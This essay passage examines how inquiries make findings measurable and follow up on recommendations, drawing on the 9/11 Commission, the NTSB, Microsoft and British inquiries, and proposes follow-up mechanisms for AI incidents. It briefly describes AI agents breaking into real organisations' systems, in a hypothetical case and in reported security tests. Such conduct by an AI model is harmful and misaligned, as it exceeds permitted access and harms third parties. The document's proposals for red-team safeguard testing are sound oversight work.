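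Microsoft fixed the practice that the board had described, and by September 2024 it was storing these keys in secure hardware and replacing them automatically. It is harder to tell whether the culture improved. In November 2025 the company reported that its engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points since early 2024, but the figure comes from its own survey. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after Microsoft's first fix proved incomplete. The break-ins don't show that the reforms failed either, since the flaws were in a version that customers run on their own servers. The board might have settled the question by repeating its review, but it closed in January 2025.

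In the early 1990s, the US National Intelligence Council created a post to evaluate intelligence agencies' work. A decade later, according to Nolte in *Preserving Central Intelligence*, the post had not led to rigorous study of organisational and cultural lessons. He recommended copying the US Army's practice of routinely reviewing its operations, including successful ones.

### How to make a cultural finding usable

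The *Columbia* and Microsoft cases suggest that a usable cultural finding needs to describe behaviour that an outsider could observe and identify a cause in people's incentives, such as a bonus, a deadline or a reporting line. It also needs to give a measure of the behaviour and set a date for measuring it again. The term "groupthink" on its own does none of this. The *Columbia* board was strong on describing behaviour and identifying its causes. The Microsoft review described behaviour well but left the measures and dates mostly to the company.

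Suppose an AI developer releases a model that breaks into a customer's systems. A monitoring tool had flagged similar behaviour three times during testing, but nobody had looked into it. Staff tell the inquiry that they were rushing to meet the release date.

The investigators count all 200 serious alerts from the past two years, not just those three, and include the ones that turned out to be harmless. In ordinary weeks, staff investigated 102 of 120 alerts (85%) within two days. In the four weeks before a release, they investigated only 28 of 80 (35%) that quickly, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

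Staff may have had too much to do, so the investigators also look at the busiest ordinary weeks, when each person had as many alerts as before a release. Staff still investigated 80% of the alerts in those weeks, so workload explains little of the gap. The investigators learn that the people on call report to the release manager, who loses a bonus if the model is late. Messages show the manager asking staff to leave alerts until after the launch.

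| Part of the finding | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Staff became complacent about safety | Staff investigated 35% of serious alerts within two days before releases, against 85% at other times |
| Cause | The company valued speed too highly | On-call staff report to a manager who loses a bonus if a release is late |
| Measure | Leaders should set a better example | Staff should investigate at least 80% of serious alerts within two days before a release |
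| Date | None | Outsiders repeat the count after six months and again after two years |

The company moves the on-call staff to a manager with no release target and ends the bonus. Six months later, staff have investigated 32 of 40 alerts before releases, which just meets the 80% target. But they could have met it by labelling awkward alerts as minor. The outsiders should therefore check a random sample of the minor alerts and trigger a few realistic false alerts without warning to see how staff respond.

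If the figure had stayed near 35%, the investigators would have learned that either the bonus and the reporting line were not the main cause or the company had found another way to pressure the on-call staff. They could not have learned this from a finding that the company "valued speed too highly".

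## Keeping recommendations alive after the report

Somebody has to repeat the count months later to learn whether an organisation's habits have changed. By then, most inquiries have closed, their staff have returned to other jobs, and their chairs can no longer summon anybody. Often only the organisation that failed is still tracking what it promised. Former inquiry members, legislators and auditors have all tried to follow up after inquiries closed, and one British judge did so himself by refusing to close his.

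### The 9/11 commissioners' report card

The 9/11 Commission closed in August 2004, before Congress passed any of its proposals. Its ten members then set up a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to press for all 41 recommendations. Kean and Hamilton ran it with a tiny staff from an office in Washington, according to Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006). The group had no legal powers, but reporters and members of Congress still took the commissioners' calls.

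In December 2005, a year after Congress created the DNI, the commissioners graded the government's progress on 41 recommendations. The 9/11 Public Discourse Project's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005) gave 17 of them a D or an F (12 Ds and five Fs, including pluses and minuses). The rest got 12 Bs, nine Cs, two incompletes and one A-minus, which was for work against terrorist financing.

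Each grade came with a short explanation, and two also had a condition. Congress got an F for handing out homeland security money without regard to risk, but the commissioners promised to raise the grade to an A if a House provision became law, so legislators could see which vote would improve it.

The project shut down at the end of that month, as Indiana University's *A Guide to the Papers in the Modern Political Papers Collections* records. In the 2006 elections, the Democrats promised to enact the commission's remaining proposals, and they won both houses of Congress. The Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act followed in August 2007. It tied more grant money to risk, turned a weak civil liberties board into an independent agency, and made the government publish its total spending on national intelligence. The election probably mattered more than the grades, but the commissioners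 had already given the winners a list of proposals to enact.

Parts of the 2007 Act have been delayed or weakened. It required the Department of Homeland Security to have every US-bound shipping container scanned abroad by 2012, which the commission had not proposed, and the department has repeatedly postponed the deadline. In January 2025 President Trump removed the civil liberties board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

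The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), published just before the 25th anniversary of the attacks, lets readers compare some of the early grades with what happened later.

| Recommendation | Grade in December 2005 | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the total intelligence budget | F | The government has published it every year since 2007 |
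| Share information across government | D | Much better, but agencies have recently kept more of their analysis to themselves |
| Reform Congress's oversight of intelligence | D | Partly adopted |
| Create a director of national intelligence | B | The post exists, but the committee has concerns about the size of the office and the director's role |
| Create a national counterterrorism center | B | Still exists, and the committee considers it critical |
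| Record travellers' fingerprints or faces on entry and exit | B | Works at most types of entry point; unfinished for exits |

The early grades were a poor guide to later progress. The budget recommendation went from an F to full adoption in two years, and the committee thinks this simple change did a lot of good with no obvious harm to security. It needed only one decision, and anyone can check whether the budget figure has been published. The border system got a B because the government had installed equipment at 115 airports, but recording people as they leave, especially by road, has proved much harder.

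Other proposals failed or did not last. The CIA and the Pentagon both opposed moving the CIA's paramilitary operations to the military, and Congress never made the change. Congress created a center on weapons proliferation in 2004, but the DNI's office absorbed most of it in 2025.

Congress did least about the recommendations for reforming its own oversight of intelligence, which the commission had called "dysfunctional". The commission recommended either a single intelligence committee for both houses or one committee in each house that controlled both policy and spending. The Senate dropped its eight-year limit on intelligence committee membership and voted in October 2004 for a new subcommittee on intelligence spending, which it has still not set up. The House created a panel of members from its intelligence and spending committees in 2007 and disbanded it four years later. The commission's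 plan would have taken power from members of the spending committees, and nobody outside Congress can make them give it up.

The House committee now wants policy and spending brought closer together. It has an interest in this change, which might give it power over money, but its admission that Congress has not finished the job is believable because it reflects badly on Congress. The committee also concludes that the adopted reforms have largely succeeded, because there has been no second attack on the scale of 9/11. That conclusion is less convincing, since the committee itself accepts that luck, alert citizens and foreign partners also helped. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one of the committee's witnesses, Bruce Hoffman of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the absence of such an attack "a towering achievement" but warned that parts of the security structure built after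 the attacks were shrinking or being dismantled.

### A duty to reply

The National Transportation Safety Board doesn't have to rely on former members to follow up on its recommendations in their free time. By September 2025 it had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It can't enforce any of them, but the government department it deals with most must respond to those it receives.

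The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* gives the secretary of transportation 90 days to tell the National Transportation Safety Board in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department will do and reasons for anything it won't. The board puts the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. Each year the secretary must also explain to Congress any missed deadlines on airline safety. A department order (DOT, 2026) shortens the time for a reply to urgent recommendations to 30 days.

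The board then labels the reply. PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations*, a page from the federal regulator of pipelines and hazardous materials, lists the labels for open recommendations: acceptable response, acceptable alternate response, unacceptable response, response received, and awaiting response. The board decides when to close each recommendation, and closing one usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

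The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed that year as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of about 90%. The board's website lists fewer for the same year, 67 and 9, a rate of 88%.

The rate for the FAA was much lower, at 60%. The board closed nine of its recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and six as unacceptable, though 15 cases are too few to conclude much from. Another 60 were still open with replies the board considered unacceptable, and these don't count against the success rate until the board closes them. *Up in the Air*, a joint investigation by Arnolt Center and the broadcaster InvestigateTV, covered a longer period and found that nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had been either closed as unacceptable or replaced after another crash.

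### What the board could not do after the Washington collision

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. That March the National Transportation Safety Board made urgent recommendations about the airspace around the airport, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. Action on the 50 recommendations in the board's final report, which came a year after the crash, has taken much longer.

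One of these would require aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. Most aircraft there must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their own position. In the board's simulations, ADS-B In could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, according to *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026).

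In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill requiring the equipment, but in the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds needed under fast-track rules. The House passed its own bill by 396 to 10 in April 2026, and the two chambers then argued for months over the differences. The NTSB had objected to the original House bill, and its staff published a comparison of that bill with the board's recommendations. In July the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps (WTOP, *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress*, 2026).

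FAA head Bryan Bedford told Reuters that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The duty to reply required the transportation department to answer the board, but it could not force the FAA to write a rule, and it doesn't apply to Congress.

On 7 December 2026 the two chambers' negotiators announced a deal, though Congress still had to vote on the final text. Aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031, almost seven years after the collision (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Many of the victims' relatives had gone to the Capitol several times to lobby for the reforms, according to the Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The board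 gave the families and legislators a clear standard for judging each bill, but much of the political pressure came from the families, as it had after 9/11.

The deal also has its own follow-up. The bill would narrow an exemption for sensitive missions, which the military had used to fly near busy airports without broadcasting its position. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change. This is a good test because it measures what pilots do, so an agency could not pass it just by issuing a new policy.

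### Why acceptance rates are hard to compare

The NTSB's 90% is hard to compare with the tenth of intelligence recommendations that Zegart found the government had fully implemented before 9/11, because the recommendations called for very different kinds of change. In 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard, because a small locking ring was missing from its tail controls. The board asked the manufacturer for better maintenance instructions, and the manual now includes an instruction to fit a new ring whenever mechanics repair or take apart that part of the controls. The company could make this change without a new law and without taking away anyone's budget.

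Suppose, for example, that recipients adopt 90% of narrow technical requests and 30% of broad proposals, whoever makes them.

| | Narrow requests adopted | Broad proposals adopted | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety board | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 84% |
| Commission | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 36% |

The two bodies are equally persuasive, but the board's rate is more than twice as high because it mostly recommends easy changes. A body could raise its rate by no longer recommending difficult ones.

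The rates also depend on who judges progress. The NTSB's members assess the replies to their own recommendations, and the 9/11 commissioners graded the government, whereas British departments often report on their own progress. It makes more sense to compare similar recommendations to the same recipient over time, and to publish the number that have stalled beside the success rate.

### Tracking by Parliament and auditors

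Most British inquiries have had no rule requiring a reply to their recommendations and no permanent body to follow up. In 2017 the Institute for Government looked at 68 inquiries since 1990 and found that parliamentary select committees had fully followed up only six. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in 2018 that nobody in government was responsible for tracking recommendations across inquiries.

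Neglecting an inquiry's recommendations can have serious consequences. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people. In 2013 the coroner asked the government to make its guidance on fire safety in buildings clearer. The government had still not published a revised version four years later, in June 2017, when a fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people. Clearer guidance might not have prevented the second fire, since the manufacturers of Grenfell's cladding and insulation had also misled their customers.

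In September 2024 the Grenfell inquiry recommended a public record of what the government does about each recommendation. That month the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee proposed a permanent committee of both houses to monitor progress. In February 2025 the government agreed to publish a record covering inquiries that had reported since 2024, but said a new committee was a matter for Parliament.

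The public record is an improvement, because journalists and victims no longer have to search old ministerial statements to learn what the government promised. But a department that describes its own progress can call a recommendation complete when it has only written a plan. An auditor would ask for proof, as the GAO does with its own recommendations in the United States. Agencies usually carry out about three-quarters of the GAO's recommendations within four years. The GAO has experienced staff, access to agencies' files and direct contact with the committees that set their budgets. A new British committee would need its own auditors, or the National Audit Office's help, to do the same.

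### The inquiry that stayed open

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, British hospitals infected more than 30,000 people with HIV or hepatitis through contaminated blood and blood products. Sir Brian Langstaff, a former High Court judge, published the main report of his inquiry into the infections in May 2024. He gave the government a year to commit to each recommendation or explain why it would not, and he kept the inquiry open to monitor the government's response.

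The government set up a compensation scheme, but payments were slow. Langstaff held two more days of hearings in May 2025 and questioned the minister responsible. In July he published an additional report, which found that only 460 people had received their full compensation. Less than two weeks later the government accepted several of his new recommendations and promised to consult on others.

The speed of that response is good evidence that keeping an inquiry open can work. Langstaff could still call witnesses, which a retired chair could not have done. But the approach may not work as well for every kind of recommendation. The hearings were mainly about compensation, where anyone can count the people still waiting. It would have been much harder to show whether doctors had become more open about their mistakes.

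A chair who stays on also has to judge the response to his own recommendations, and may be slow to see that one of them was wrong. The Australian state of Victoria avoided this problem after the 2009 bushfires. The royal commission closed as planned, and the state appointed a former police chief, Neil Comrie, to monitor progress on each recommendation and report to parliament. An AI inquiry could do the same by naming a monitor in its report and asking for funding for two or three years of checks.

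### Writing a recommendation that somebody can check

A monitor can do little with vague advice. In its 2026 review, the House Intelligence Committee wrote that the intelligence agencies and policymakers "must carefully consider how to prevent AI tools from being leveraged" by terrorists and other rogue actors. Officials could comply with that just by meeting to discuss the problem. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report* singled out the sentence when it mocked the review for warning about AI at length without proposing anything specific.

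The committee's advice covers too many dangers to track at once, so a usable version has to focus on one. The version below deals with biological weapons, one of the threats in the review. Its dates and numbers are only examples.

| Part | Trackable version |
|---|---|
| Action | Before a company releases a model more capable than its last, government testers make 200 attempts to get past its safeguards against helping to build biological weapons. The company fixes any weakness they find |
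| Owner | The secretary of commerce for the tests; a named executive at each company for the fixes |
| Deadline | Tests begin by 30 June 2027; the company fixes each weakness before release |
| Evidence of completion | A signed record of every attempt, and a repeat of the successful ones that shows they no longer work |
| Retest | Different testers try new methods after six months, and again whenever the company changes the safeguards |
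| Expiry | 31 December 2029, unless an outside review finds that the tests are still useful |

If none of the 200 attempts succeeds, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1.5%. But terrorists might think of a method the testers didn't, so the retest needs new people and new methods. The record of attempts would have to stay confidential because it would be a guide to attacking the model, but the government could publish the totals.

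Two owners are needed because the company should not judge its own compliance and the government can't repair the model. The expiry date means somebody has to decide whether the rule is still worth the effort. Otherwise companies might keep running a test that every model passes easily while a newer danger goes unchecked. Reviewers would need to be careful, because a few years without a failure could mean either that the test is out of date or that companies are preparing properly for it.

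### When the model has already gone

Airlines can have until 2031 to install new equipment because most of their planes will still be flying, but AI models don't last that long. A recommendation to fix the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, for example, would not have applied to its successor. Recommendations should instead cover any model with a certain ability, or any test of a certain kind, and should fall due before the next release or test.

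The other difficulty is that each developer needs to learn from its rivals' failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents that attacked real organisations during security tests. McGregor started the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, because companies were repeating each other's mistakes. He had hoped they would contribute their own cases, but after eight years of work on the database, he reports in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that few have. He blames this largely on their fear that a frank record of harm will help somebody sue.

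McGregor suggests that a company's lawyers turn its incidents into new engineering requirements without adding to its legal risk. This could make the company's own products safer, but its competitors would learn nothing. His advice to governments is more useful here. He thinks they should begin by collecting AI security incidents, because they have long experience of sharing information about software flaws and companies are less likely to resist. Break-ins by AI agents would fit well into such a system.

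The lessons of one accident can spread through an industry. After an engine-room fire on a New York ferry in December 2022, the NTSB made recommendations to the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for many vessels. The bureau began changing its rules on fuel pipes and agreed to raise the problem with the international association of such bodies, which then published guidance for its members that could affect ship design around the world.

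AI has no equally established network, so a standing board would have to do more of this itself. It could send each recommendation to every developer of similar models, and the law could require a reply within 30 days. Each developer would have to say whether and how it had looked for the same weakness, and what it had found. The public could see which developers had not replied, even if the technical details stayed secret.

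### Audits, contracts and insurance

A company can reply promptly to recommendations without acting on them. Regular audits would make this harder to hide, as long as the auditors can see logs and run tests as well as read the company's policies. The board or a regulator should assign the auditor, so that the company can't pick a lenient one.

Governments also buy a lot of AI, and they could refuse to sign or renew contracts with companies that have ignored a serious recommendation. They could start fairly quickly because they would be setting terms for their own purchases, not regulating the whole industry. The threat is weaker when an agency has no good alternative. American agencies kept relying on Microsoft after the Cyber Safety Review Board's harsh 2024 report because moving their email and documents elsewhere would have been slow and expensive. Agencies could write contracts that let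 them withhold part of each payment until an auditor confirms the fix, which is easier to carry out than a threat to leave.

Insurers have changed companies' security habits before. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many refused to cover companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password. They could charge more, or refuse cover, when an AI developer has not acted on a recommendation. So far they have little data on which AI practices lead to claims, and some have tried to exclude AI from ordinary policies altogether. The largest developers could also afford to go without insurance, unless the law required it. Insurance may therefore influence the many smaller companies that use AI agents more than the few that build the most capable models.
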